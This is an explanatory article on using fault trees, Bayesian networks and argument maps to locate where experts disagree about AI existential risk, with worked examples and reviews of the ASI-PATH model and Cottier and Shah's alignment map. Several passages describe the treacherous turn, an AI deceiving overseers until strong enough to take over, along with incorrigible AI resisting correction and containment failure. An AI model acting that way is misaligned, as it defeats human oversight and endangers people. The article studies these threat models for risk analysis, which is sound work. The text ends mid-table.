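# Bayesian network and argument-map models of expert disagreement about transformative AI

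## How a diagram can show where two experts disagree

Models of expert disagreement about transformative AI are diagrams that break a forecast into the claims behind it, so that people with different forecasts can compare their views claim by claim. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The forecasts are mostly about when such AI will arrive and whether it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Researchers have built these diagrams since about 2016. Some include probabilities, while others use only words. In recent years, researchers have also begun using language models to draw them from written arguments.

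Experts' forecasts vary widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The gap between some well-known experts is even wider. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Sources can also differ on one person's estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, at about 50%, while *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that he called 10%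 "not unreasonable".

If one expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 1%, the numbers alone don't show why they differ. The experts might disagree about how soon powerful AI will come, whether engineers can control it, or how much damage an uncontrolled system could do.

### Four kinds of diagram

Every diagram discussed here has nodes, which stand for claims or quantities, and edges, which are lines or arrows showing that one node bears on another. The example throughout is a short argument in which a highly capable AI arrives, its goals are misaligned (different from what people intended), and a catastrophe follows.

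An argument map joins claims by support and objection, usually without probabilities. With a plus for support and a minus for objection, the example might look like this:

```
Advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe
  + Highly capable AI will arrive with misaligned goals
      - Developers will catch misaligned goals in testing
  + Such an AI would take control away from people
      - People could switch it off
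          - It would hide its aims until they no longer could
```

The two reasons marked with a plus are what Wikipedia's *Argument map* calls co-premises, meaning that neither supports the conclusion without the other. An objection can also target an inference instead of a claim. For example, a critic might accept both reasons but deny that losing control amounts to an existential catastrophe. The map doesn't show how much weight each reason or objection carries, so two people can accept every line of it, including the objections, and still give forecasts of 20% and 1%.

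A fault tree starts with a failure and works down through the events that could cause it. Events joined by an AND must all happen to cause the event above them, while any one of the events joined by an OR is enough.

```
Existential catastrophe
  AND
   |-- Highly capable AI arrives
   |-- Its goals are misaligned
   |     OR
   |      |-- Designers specify the wrong goal
   |      |-- Training instils a goal nobody specified
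   |-- Nobody stops it in time
```

An analyst can assign a probability to each event at the bottom of the diagram. If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate takes one minus the probability that none of them happens. Two possible sources of misalignment, each with probability 0.3, therefore give a combined probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. But the gates themselves are deterministic, so in the diagram the catastrophe is certain once the three main events have occurred.

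A Bayesian network removes that restriction. It is a diagram of nodes and arrows without loops, in which a node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states.

```
Capable AI arrives ---> Misaligned ---> Catastrophe
        |                                    ^
        +------------------------------------+
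```

Both the arrows and the numbers can come from data or from experts (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024, *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*). Nobody has a dataset of past AI catastrophes, so here both come largely from elicitation, a structured procedure for getting concepts or probabilities from experts.

What makes the network more than a picture is a rule for combining the tables. For nodes X₁ to Xₙ,

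P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The left side is the probability of one complete state, in which every node has a specific value. The right side multiplies together one entry from each node's table. The probability of catastrophe is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete states in which catastrophe occurs.

The rule saves work only where arrows are missing. A yes/no node with k yes/no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, each giving the probability of "yes" for one combination of the parents' values. In the small network above, arrival needs one number, misalignment two and catastrophe four, which makes seven. A plain list of the eight possible states also needs seven, since the eighth follows from the rest. The saving is much greater in a larger network with relatively few arrows. *Inference in Graded Bayesian Networks* (2019) describes a printer-troubleshooting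 network with 24 yes/no variables. A full list would have 16,777,216 entries, but the network needs only 95. A node with ten parents, however, still needs 1,024 numbers, which is too many to ask an expert for in an interview.

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network extended with decisions and with outcomes that somebody values. A standard illustration, in *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012), is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. In the AI example the decision might be a year's delay for testing:

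```
[Delay a year?] ---> Misaligned ---> Catastrophe ---> <Value>
       |                                                 ^
       +-------------------------------------------------+
```

(The arrival node is still in the model but is left out of the drawing to save room.) The usual task is to find the choice with the highest expected value. Suppose delay halves the chance of misalignment but causes a loss of 5 units, while a catastrophe causes a loss of 100. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, delay lowers the expected loss from 20 units to 15. For someone who puts it at 1.2%, delay raises the expected loss from 1.2 units to 5.6. The two people therefore want opposite policies, even though they have the same values and the same beliefs about what delay would do.

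### Ann and Bob

Two invented experts, Ann and Bob, both accept the three-node network. Ann puts 0.8 on the arrival of highly capable AI by some agreed date, 0.5 on misalignment if it arrives, and 0.5 on catastrophe if it arrives misaligned. Bob's numbers are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. For the moment both assume that no other road leads to the catastrophe, so the remaining entries in that table are zero. The answers follow by multiplication:

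Ann: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%
Bob: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2%

If we measure a node's share of the gap by swapping in the other expert's number and subtracting, the answer depends on whose network we start with. Using Ann's arrival number in Bob's network raises his forecast from 1.2% to 1.6%, a change of 0.4 points, or 2% of the 18.8-point gap. Using Bob's arrival number in Ann's network lowers her forecast from 20% to 15%, a change of 5 points, or 27% of the gap.

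Ratios behave better. Ann's answer is 16.7 times Bob's, and that ratio is exactly the product of the ratios at the three nodes. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(0.20 / 0.012) = log(0.8 / 0.6) + log(0.5 / 0.1) + log(0.5 / 0.2)

Each term on the right, divided by the total, is that node's share of the gap.

| Node | Ann | Bob | Ratio | Natural log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI arrives | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.288 | 10% |
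| Misaligned, given arrival | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.00 | 1.609 | 57% |
| Catastrophe, given both | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.916 | 33% |
| Answer | 0.20 | 0.012 | 16.67 | 2.813 | 100% |

If Ann and Bob have only one afternoon to argue, they should not spend it on timelines. If Bob fully accepted Ann's view on timelines, his final estimate would be 1.6%, compared with 6% if he accepted her view on misalignment.

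Energy economists have long used this kind of arithmetic. *A Logarithmic Mean Divisia Index Decomposition of CO2 Emissions from Energy Use* (2024) uses a version of it to divide the change in Romania's emissions between 2008 and 2022 among factors such as population, economic output and energy consumption. The same arithmetic works equally well on real forecasters, including the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and the reviewers who put their own numbers on his six premises.

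The method fails if an expert answers zero, because zero has no logarithm, and at least one participant in the real debate reportedly gives an answer of effectively zero. Shares can also be negative. If Bob had put arrival at 0.9, higher than Ann, that node would contribute about −5%, because it would bring their answers closer together. Such differences can cancel completely, so two people can disagree at every node and still reach the same forecast. For example, 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 both equal 4%.

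The size of each share also depends on how the person drawing the diagram divides the argument into steps. Suppose someone splits misalignment into two successive steps, with Ann and Bob differing by the same ratio at each. Each step would account for about 29% of the gap, and catastrophe, still at 33%, would have the largest share, even though neither Ann nor Bob had changed their mind.

### When catastrophe has a second cause

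So far the model has allowed catastrophe only if AI is misaligned. But people could also misuse an aligned AI to cause one, so suppose Ann and Bob both assign a 0.05 chance of catastrophe if capable AI arrives and is aligned. Ann's forecast becomes 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 22%, and Bob's becomes 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 3.9%.

The answer is now a sum of two products, and the log of a sum does not split into separate terms. One can still start from Bob's network and replace his tables with Ann's one at a time, recording how much the log of the answer changes at each step. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues developed this procedure for comparing two datasets in *Why did the distribution change?* (2021). In one test, they used American census records from 1994 and a graph in which education affects occupation and both affect income. They found that almost all of the difference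 in income between men and women came from the table for occupation given education.

A table's contribution to the gap between Bob's 3.9% and Ann's 22% depends on which of Bob's tables have already been replaced with Ann's. Both sequences below replace the arrival number first.

| Order of replacement | Forecast after each step | Arrival | Misalignment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, misalignment, catastrophe | 5.2%, 10%, 22% | 16.6% | 37.8% | 45.6% |
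| Arrival, catastrophe, misalignment | 5.2%, 7.6%, 22% | 16.6% | 61.4% | 21.9% |
| Average over all six orders | | 16.6% | 49.6% | 33.8% |

The biggest source of the dispute is catastrophe in one order and misalignment, by a wide margin, in the other. The order matters because the effect of replacing Bob's misalignment number depends on which catastrophe table is used. In Bob's table, misalignment raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 20%, so the replacement has a modest effect. In Ann's table, it raises the chance from 5% to 50%, so the same replacement has a much larger effect. Arrival doesn't have this problem because it still multiplies everything else.

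The last row of the table uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each contribution over every possible order. Budhathoki and colleagues use it to keep the result from being arbitrary, and *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) uses it to divide output growth among inputs and technologies. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) object that when the causes act in only one order, the average includes orders that could never happen, which makes the shares wrong. Their cases come from online retail, where a price changes first and sales respond.

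That objection has less force for Ann and Bob. Arrival does come before misalignment in the world, but we are comparing two sets of opinions, and neither expert's opinions came first. The average is a fair summary, but it hides the fact that misalignment's share can be anywhere from 38% to 61%. When the orders give such different results, a report should give the range.

### Different numbers or different diagrams

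*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (2013) describes a network as a structure, which is the nodes and arrows, and a set of parameters, which are the numbers in the tables. Two experts have a parameter disagreement if they accept the same diagram but put different numbers in it, and a structural disagreement if they would draw different diagrams or define the nodes differently.

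Ann and Bob have a parameter disagreement by design. A third expert, Carol, thinks a frightening but survivable accident will probably come first. She gives such an accident a probability of 0.8 if capable AI arrives. She expects governments to clamp down afterward, so she would then give 0.1 for misalignment and 0.1 for catastrophe given misalignment. Without an accident, she agrees with Ann on every number. Like Ann at the start, she thinks catastrophe can come only through misalignment. Her forecast of catastrophe is 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.6%, compared with Ann's original 20%.

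Ann's diagram has no box for an accident. If an interviewer makes Carol fill in Ann's three boxes and she does the sums correctly, she will give 0.8 for arrival, 0.18 for misalignment and 0.32 for catastrophe given misalignment. The log-ratio method will then attribute 70% of the gap to misalignment and 30% to catastrophe given misalignment. Both percentages are arithmetically correct, but they don't show that Ann and Carol disagree only about the accident.

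The interviewer may not even get the right total. The 0.32 is higher than one would guess because, if the AI turned out misaligned, it is more likely that no accident had put people on guard. If Carol averages over accidents without accounting for this, she will answer 0.18 again, and her forecast will fall to 2.6%.

Swapping numbers between networks finds only parameter disagreements, because a number can move only if the other network has a place for it. Budhathoki and colleagues explicitly restrict themselves to cases where the probabilities change and the graph stays the same. When Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with a wrong graph or missing arrows, the method failed to identify the true causes.

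A partial remedy is to add Carol's accident to the shared diagram and ask Ann about it. She might think an accident unlikely, or she might expect one but doubt that anyone would respond, in which case she would write 0.5 in every row. Either way, both of them can now see the dispute as a difference between numbers. The drawback is longer tables, because the extra parent takes misalignment from two entries to four and catastrophe from four to eight.

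Differences in definition are harder to fix. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The same article cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. Entering both figures in a node labelled "catastrophe" would show a more than twentyfold disagreement, even though the two estimates have different deadlines and death tolls. Some of the disagreement is real, because the same forecasters put the chance of a billion deaths by 2050 below 5%. That includes any case in which AI kills everyone within ten years, so their forecast implies a chance below 5% for Hubinger's outcome too. These figures aren't enough to tell how much of the remaining gap is real.

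### Sensitivity analysis

Modellers usually ask a different question, which is how far a network's output moves when an input changes. This is called sensitivity analysis, and its simplest version changes one number and holds the others fixed. At Ann's original numbers, adding 0.01 to arrival raises her forecast by 0.25 percentage points, and adding 0.01 to misalignment or to catastrophe raises it by 0.4 points. At Bob's numbers, the same changes raise his forecast by 0.02, 0.12 and 0.06 points respectively, so the ranking of the nodes also depends on whose numbers are used.

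Small changes to small probabilities matter because they can have a large effect on a Bayesian network's output. In one example from *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011), moving one input from 0.02 to 0.036 shifts the output by 0.15. Forecasters of AI catastrophe often work with probabilities this small, and 2% and 4% can feel like the same answer.

Changing one number at a time can also miss the combined effect of changing several. In an example from Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, increasing the chance of a positive result on either of two medical tests alone barely affects the probability of disease, but increasing both raises it steeply. They recommend treating many inputs as uncertain at once and measuring how much of the output's variation each one accounts for, alone and in combination with the rest.

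None of this shows by itself where two experts disagree. If Bob adopts Ann's probability of 0.8 for arrival and keeps his other numbers, Ann's forecast stays at 20% and Bob's moves to 1.6%. Both forecasts still depend heavily on arrival: if news from the laboratories cut its probability to 0.1, Ann's would fall to 2.5% and Bob's to 0.2%. But Ann's forecast is 12.5 times Bob's both before and after the news. Because they give arrival the same probability, the log of their ratio at that node is zero, and the node accounts for none of the gap between their forecasts.

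People who work on these disagreements often look for cruxes, which are questions where a different answer would change a person's conclusion. Arrival is now a crux for both Ann and Bob, but it doesn't explain why they differ. A node can explain a dispute only if it affects the output and the two sides answer it differently.

The two kinds of analysis are easy to confuse when an analyst gives every input a range, because a range can mean two things. It can run from Bob's number to Ann's, in which case a node they agree on has a range of zero width and drops out of the analysis. It can also show how unsure each of them is. Ann and Bob could both put arrival at 0.8 and both say that anything from 0.3 to 0.95 would not surprise them. The analysis would then rank arrival high, which is right for someone choosing what to research, but learning the answer would multiply both forecasts by the same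 factor and leave the ratio between them unchanged.

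## A fault tree of the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel (2016–2017)

When researchers first used a diagram of this kind to model a real dispute about superintelligence, they had to choose the experts' numbers themselves, whereas Ann and Bob had supplied their own. The experts were Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who builds open-source systems and thinks Bostrom exaggerates the danger.

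Barrett and Baum (2016) published the fault tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, a year before the numbers were published. Its top event is a global catastrophe due to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They called the model ASI-PATH and took its structure from the published literature.

The tree covers one kind of scenario. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware, and it undergoes recursive self-improvement, in which each version makes a more intelligent one. This "takeoff" produces an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough of a lead to dominate the world, and the ASI uses that lead to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum don't define "catastrophe", but they assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an ASI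 is not in itself a catastrophe.

```
ASI catastrophe
  AND
   |-- The ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage
   |     AND
   |      |-- P1  Superintelligence from takeoff is possible
   |      |-- P2  People create a seed AI
   |      |-- P3  Containment fails
   |-- The ASI's actions are unsafe
         AND
          |-- P4  Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
          |-- P5  The AI does not make its own goals safe
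          |-- P6  Nothing deters it from acting unsafely
```

The labels P1 to P6 come from the 2017 follow-up. All six conditions must hold, so breaking any one prevents the catastrophe. Most of the gates below them are OR gates. A seed AI could be a new design, a copy of a whole human brain or something else. P4 covers three approaches to safe goals: proving safety mathematically before launch, training the AI during takeoff, and anything else. Each can fail in five ways (nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens), either before or during takeoff. This branch therefore ends in 30 events.

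Barrett and Baum added five interventions as decision nodes, with arrows into the parts of the tree they might change. Review boards could stop a dangerous seed AI project or insist on containment. Support for safety research acts on the 30 events under P4. Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces, might let people keep up with a slow takeoff, though not a fast one. Confinement makes escape less likely by cutting the AI off from the world, and enforcement does so by using other AIs to police it.

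Barrett and Baum were unsure whether some of the gates should be AND or OR. Suppose safety measures before launch and safety measures during takeoff each have a 0.4 chance of failing, independently. If either set is enough to make the AI's goals safe, both must fail (an AND gate), and the probability of failure is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the AI needs both sets, one failure is enough (an OR gate), and the probability is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. Barrett and Baum labelled this gate "AND/OR?" and suggested putting a probability on each version, which is a sensible way to model a structural disagreement.

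They were less careful about containment. They wrote that it fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished ASI fails, then restated this with an "and". The "and" must be right, because either safeguard would stop the AI if it worked. In a model with numbers, the slip could change the answer as much as the choice of gate did above. Their model had no numbers, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where both worked, left the probabilities to future research.

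### Three disagreements on the tree

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) supplied the first numbers for this dispute. It draws on Bostrom's book and two of Goertzel's articles, and places three disagreements at P3, P4 and P5 in the fault tree.

The modellers put Bostrom's "treacherous turn" at P3. In this scenario, an AI with the wrong values works out that people would reprogram it if they knew, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks a less-than-human AI would struggle to keep up such a deception. The modellers named his view the "sordid stumble", because the AI gives itself away before it learns to deceive. If he is right, people can spot a bad AI while it is still weak enough to contain, which lowers P3.

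P4 concerns how hard it is to give an AI human values. Bostrom argues that it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand than one that shares human values. The modellers call this the difficulty thesis. They contrast it with the "weak difficulty thesis", which Goertzel took from Kaj Sotala and which holds that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, points out that human happiness is complicated in the same way as concepts in general. AI was already getting better at learning complicated things.

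P5 concerns whether an AI with bad values would fix them itself. Bostrom expects it to protect its current goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. He calls this goal-content integrity. The modellers attributed the opposite idea to Goertzel. Under this idea, called "ultimate value convergence", nearly all superintelligent minds end up with the same universal values. Those values might suit humans, although Goertzel warned that they could be abstract enough to include systems we would find abhorrent.

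| Node | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| P4: humans fail to make goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P5: AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | | | 0.25 |

The modellers, not Bostrom or Goertzel, chose these numbers. The probabilities represent what each man's arguments imply, and the weights show how convincing the modellers found those arguments. They favoured Goertzel on P3 and P4 because the AI of 2017 could learn difficult tasks such as face recognition but was nowhere near able to fool people with elaborate lies. They favoured Bostrom on P5 because they saw no reason for all AIs to converge on the same values. They set P1, P2 and P6 to 1 for convenience.

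Each weighted value is an average of the two men's probabilities. At P4, for example, it is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.55. The right-hand branch of the tree, where the ASI's actions are unsafe, is P4 × P5 × P6:

Bostrom: 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855
Goertzel: 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.20
Weighted: 0.55 × 0.905 × 1 = 0.498

With P1 and P2 set to 1, the left-hand branch equals P3. Multiplying its three values by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51 respectively gives catastrophe probabilities of 51%, 10% and 25%.

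Giving Bostrom and Goertzel equal weight at every node yields 26%, almost the same as the modellers' 25%. The closeness is a coincidence, because the modellers' preference for Goertzel on two nodes nearly cancels their preference for Bostrom on the third. Reversing those preferences, with weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 on Bostrom, would yield 24%.

The method also treats who is right at each node as a separate question. Someone who thinks either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about everything, but has no idea which, should average 51% and 10% and get 31%.

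The model's answer stays between 10% and 51% for any choice of weights. Yampolskiy is one of the three modellers, but his own estimate of doom, given as 99.99% in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), is higher than their model can produce.

Baum and colleagues said they made the estimates "with little effort", that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that both men might be mistaken. They thought 25% was probably too high, mainly because nobody can be sure that a seed AI will ever exist. Lowering P2 for both men would still leave Bostrom's forecast five times Goertzel's, as with arrival for Ann and Bob.

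### Which node carried the dispute

The model is a plain product, so the log-ratio method from the Ann and Bob example works here. It attributes 50% of the gap to P4, 39% to P5 and 11% to P3. On these numbers, Bostrom and Goertzel disagree mostly about whether people can give an AI safe goals, and very little about whether it could hide bad ones.

But the modellers decided this when they filled in the table. They limited the difference at P3 to 0.1 because spotting bad values is only one part of containment. They allowed that Bostrom and Goertzel might also disagree about other parts, but left those disagreements out of the model. Their argument for the limit is reasonable, but the limit prevents the treacherous turn from having much effect on the forecast. Even if they reversed their weights at P3 and put 0.9 on Bostrom, their forecast would rise only from 25% to 29%.

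Goertzel's argument about lying may not belong at P3. In an essay version of one of the two articles, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he uses it to support a different claim, that an AI with limited computing power will find it easier to learn human values than to fake them. An AI that people teach well will therefore probably come to hold those values. This is an argument about P4, and if an AI has the right values, it has nothing to hide and it matters less whether people could catch it lying. In a fault tree, the modellers have to choose one node for the argument or count it twice.

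Goertzel himself placed the disagreement elsewhere. His review *Superintelligence* (2015), which has the same main title as Bostrom's book, lists six tenets that he attributes to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent writer on AI risk. He tends to agree with the first four, including that superintelligence is possible and that an AI free to modify itself will probably drift away from its original goals. He partly agrees with the fifth, that it will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values. He disagrees with the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race, and suggests that such an AI might go off somewhere we can't detect and leave us alone.

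The model has no node for the step that Goertzel singled out. Formally, P4 represents whether an ASI's goals are safe, but the modellers estimated it from how hard it is to give an AI human values. An ASI that lacked human values and ignored people would therefore count as a failure. We can add a seventh node for the chance that an ASI with alien values destroys humanity, using invented values of 0.9 for Bostrom and 0.3 for Goertzel. The new node then accounts for 40% of the gap and P4's share falls to 30%, so the model's main finding depends on leaving this step out.

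### Did the tree favour one side?

The tree's framing favours Bostrom. It begins with a catastrophe, assumes an AI that could dominate the world, and describes that AI in terms of its goals. Goertzel doubts that goals will be a useful way to describe a superintelligence, and he complains that people who disagree with Bostrom get drawn into arguing on Bostrom's terms. He also thinks advanced AI would have a good chance of saving humanity from other dangers, such as terrorists with new weapons. A fault tree for AI catastrophe can't include that benefit, which is a large part of his case for going ahead with advanced AI.

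The model omits one path to unsafe goals, which lowers Goertzel's forecast. Because it multiplies P4 by P5, an ASI that starts with safe goals can never end up with unsafe ones. The modellers acknowledge in the text that convergence could pull a good AI toward bad values, but they don't include a branch for it. If all superintelligent minds converged, their starting values would make no difference. With a 0.5 chance that the universal values are unsafe, Goertzel's right-hand branch would be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and his forecast would be 25% instead of 10%. Bostrom's forecast would hardly change, so the gap between them would shrink from fivefold to about twofold.

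Goertzel would probably reject that calculation, because he doesn't expect a good AI to go bad. In the 2016 article that the modellers used, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he argues that a self-improving AI with human-like values will end up roughly where a population of self-improving humans would. More recently, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he has a mathematical argument that a compassionate, well-designed AI would probably stay compassionate. He also said that he has tried to convince himself that a nasty AI would become compassionate, but hasn't managed it. For someone that undecided, 0.5 at P5 is a fair number. The thesis that the modellers attached to P5, that nearly all superintelligent minds converge, is much stronger than anything he now defends.

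### Confinement

The model is more useful for the practical question of whether to develop AI in isolation or in the open. Bostrom has suggested a single international project whose scientists might have to work in physical isolation, while Goertzel wants open development, with the AI in contact with as many people as possible. Baum and colleagues point out that strict confinement should lower P3, because the AI has fewer ways to escape, but might raise P4, because it has fewer chances to learn human values. They did not estimate either effect.

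Suppose both men agreed that confinement would halve P3 and raise P4 to 0.95. With Bostrom's numbers, the risk would fall from 51% to 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 27%. With Goertzel's, it would rise from 10% to 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 12%. Bostrom already expects attempts at safe goals to fail, so making them harder adds little to his estimate of the risk, but it adds a lot to Goertzel's. They would therefore want opposite policies, as in the earlier example of a year's delay, because their estimates of P4 differ.

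### Replies and later models

Goertzel commented on a draft of the 2017 paper, and its acknowledgements include him but don't describe his comments. He does not seem to have published a reply. He has consistently refused to give numbers of his own. In the 2015 review he wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have no rational basis for estimating the odds of disaster, and when Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he answered "π percent" just after saying that there was no rational way to estimate it.

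The modellers called for formal surveys of experts, a larger number of experts, and estimates for the nodes they had set to 1. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sudden loss of control much more simply than ASI-PATH does. In its model, a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity goes extinct. The main safeguard is to halt development before AI gets too good at automating research, which would break the branch at P2 in Barrett and Baum's tree.

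## Cottier and Shah's map of hypotheses about alignment (2019)

A fault tree includes only events that lead to a failure, but AI safety researchers were also arguing about what form advanced AI would take and which kind of research could make it safe. In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram of those arguments with written notes. They used "alignment" to mean getting an AI system either to reliably do what its overseer intends or at least to try to, depending on the part of the diagram.

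The diagram is an argument map in which fifteen boxes contain contested hypotheses and others contain problems, research approaches and scenarios. Nearly all the hypotheses are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Cottier and Shah defined as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Arrows marked Yes, No or Defer lead out of the hypotheses, and Defer is for readers who think a question is still too vague to answer. Some arrows have a reason written beside them, and Cottier and Shah told readers not to follow an arrow if they rejected the reason.

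Cottier and Shah also warned that an arrow shows a flow of evidence or a "soft relation", not a logical implication. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* (2020), a guide to maps of the field, nevertheless lists entailment among the diagram's types of link, which is a stricter relation than they claimed.

Cottier and Shah worked out their selection criteria only in hindsight. An idea had to be closely connected to the problem of AI systems "optimizing adversarially against humans", and someone had to have explained it well enough for Cottier and Shah to find it plausible. The plausibility test is strange for a map of disagreement, because it can exclude claims that are very important to people the mapmakers think are wrong.

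They left out several premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community:

- orthogonality, the idea that an AI can combine high intelligence with almost any goal
- complexity of value, the idea that no short description captures what humans care about
- Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of a powerful optimiser to find the cases where an imperfect measure of what people want comes apart from what they want
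- the assumption that people will use AI in settings where a mistake could be catastrophic

People outside that community dispute some of these. The "ultimate value convergence" that Baum and colleagues attributed to Goertzel conflicts with orthogonality, and Bostrom's difficulty thesis depends heavily on complexity of value. The nodes for those two ideas accounted for most of the disagreement between Goertzel and Bostrom, so the 2019 map would be little help in studying it.

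### From "Agentive AGI?" to a research approach

More depends on the "Agentive AGI?" box than on any other. It concerns whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal without limit. The outline below follows one route through the notes and leaves out most of the diagram.

```
Agentive AGI?
   |  bearing on the answer:
   |     Incentive for agentive AGI?
   |        Modularity over integration?
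   |
   |-- Yes:   Incorrigible goal-directed superintelligence
   |             -> (Near) proof-level assurance of alignment
   |-- No:    Comprehensive AI services
   |             -> more room to correct course along the way
   |-- Defer: first work out what "agent" means
```

A reader with no view on "Agentive AGI?" can start with "Incentive for agentive AGI?", which is about whether single goal-directed agents have a worthwhile advantage over other very capable systems. Agents might be more efficient, or people might find them easier to think about. But people might also decide that agents are too risky or too difficult to build, however efficient they are.

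On the map, efficiency leads to "Modularity over integration?", the question of whether a collection of separate AI modules will do better than one integrated system with the same resources. Modules can specialise, but they have to share information, and each may pursue its own task at the expense of the whole. In support of modularity, Cottier and Shah cited the human economy, where almost everyone specialises despite having a general ability to learn, though they noted that this may only reflect the limited size of human brains. For integration, they cited the human mind, which seems more integrated than modular, and the success of end-to-end learning, in which one system learns a whole task instead of engineers building the system in parts.

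Suppose the reader decides that integration wins, that agents therefore have an advantage, and that the first AGI will be an agent. The next box is "Incorrigible goal-directed superintelligence", an AI far more capable than people that pursues its goal and resists correction. According to the notes on "Inconspicuous failure?", ordinary engineering might not be enough. If people block one harmful plan, the AI can switch to the most similar plan they haven't blocked. It may also have a reason to deceive them, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Testing can't rule out a failure that the system is hiding, so this reader wants a proof of alignment, or something close to one, before anyone turns the system on.

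Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020, makes the same argument more generally. An agent that optimises very hard will produce extreme outcomes, where arguments that work for normal outcomes may fail.

A reader who answers No pictures a different future, drawn mainly from K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a mind inside a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, consists of many specialised systems that together can do anything an AGI could, including developing new services. AI technology still improves itself, but no single system has to rewrite its own code.

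Shah's review reports the main objection, that integrated agents will eventually outperform modular services, and two replies to it. The first is that services can coordinate, and the second is that people once had a similar fear that firms under capitalism would grow too large.

Someone who accepts Drexler's picture will think an undetectable failure is less likely, and will find the approach that Cottier and Shah called "Use feedback loops to correct course as we go" more attractive. Researchers would build systems, see what goes wrong and fix it. This takes time, so anyone who expects a sudden jump in capabilities should doubt the approach, even if they answered No on agents.

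The No branch can still end badly. Under "Creeping failure?", small problems build up as people come to depend on AI, because at each step the economic benefit outweighs the risk. The No branch can also lead back to Yes, for example if training produces an agent that nobody set out to build, much as natural selection, which optimises for reproduction, produced humans who optimise for pleasure and other things. Cottier and Shah put this possibility in its own box, "Mesa-optimisation?".

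### What they called a crux

Cottier and Shah called only one question on their map, "Agentive AGI?", a "strong crux". They thought it seemed to separate people who want near proof-level assurance from people who doubt that alignment is a problem with no room for error. They added that the debate needed clearer notions of agency and goal-directedness, and they described "goal-directed" as "currently not formalised" in their own definition of the term.

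They gave weaker descriptions of several other hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What depends on it | How Cottier and Shah described it |
|---|---|---|
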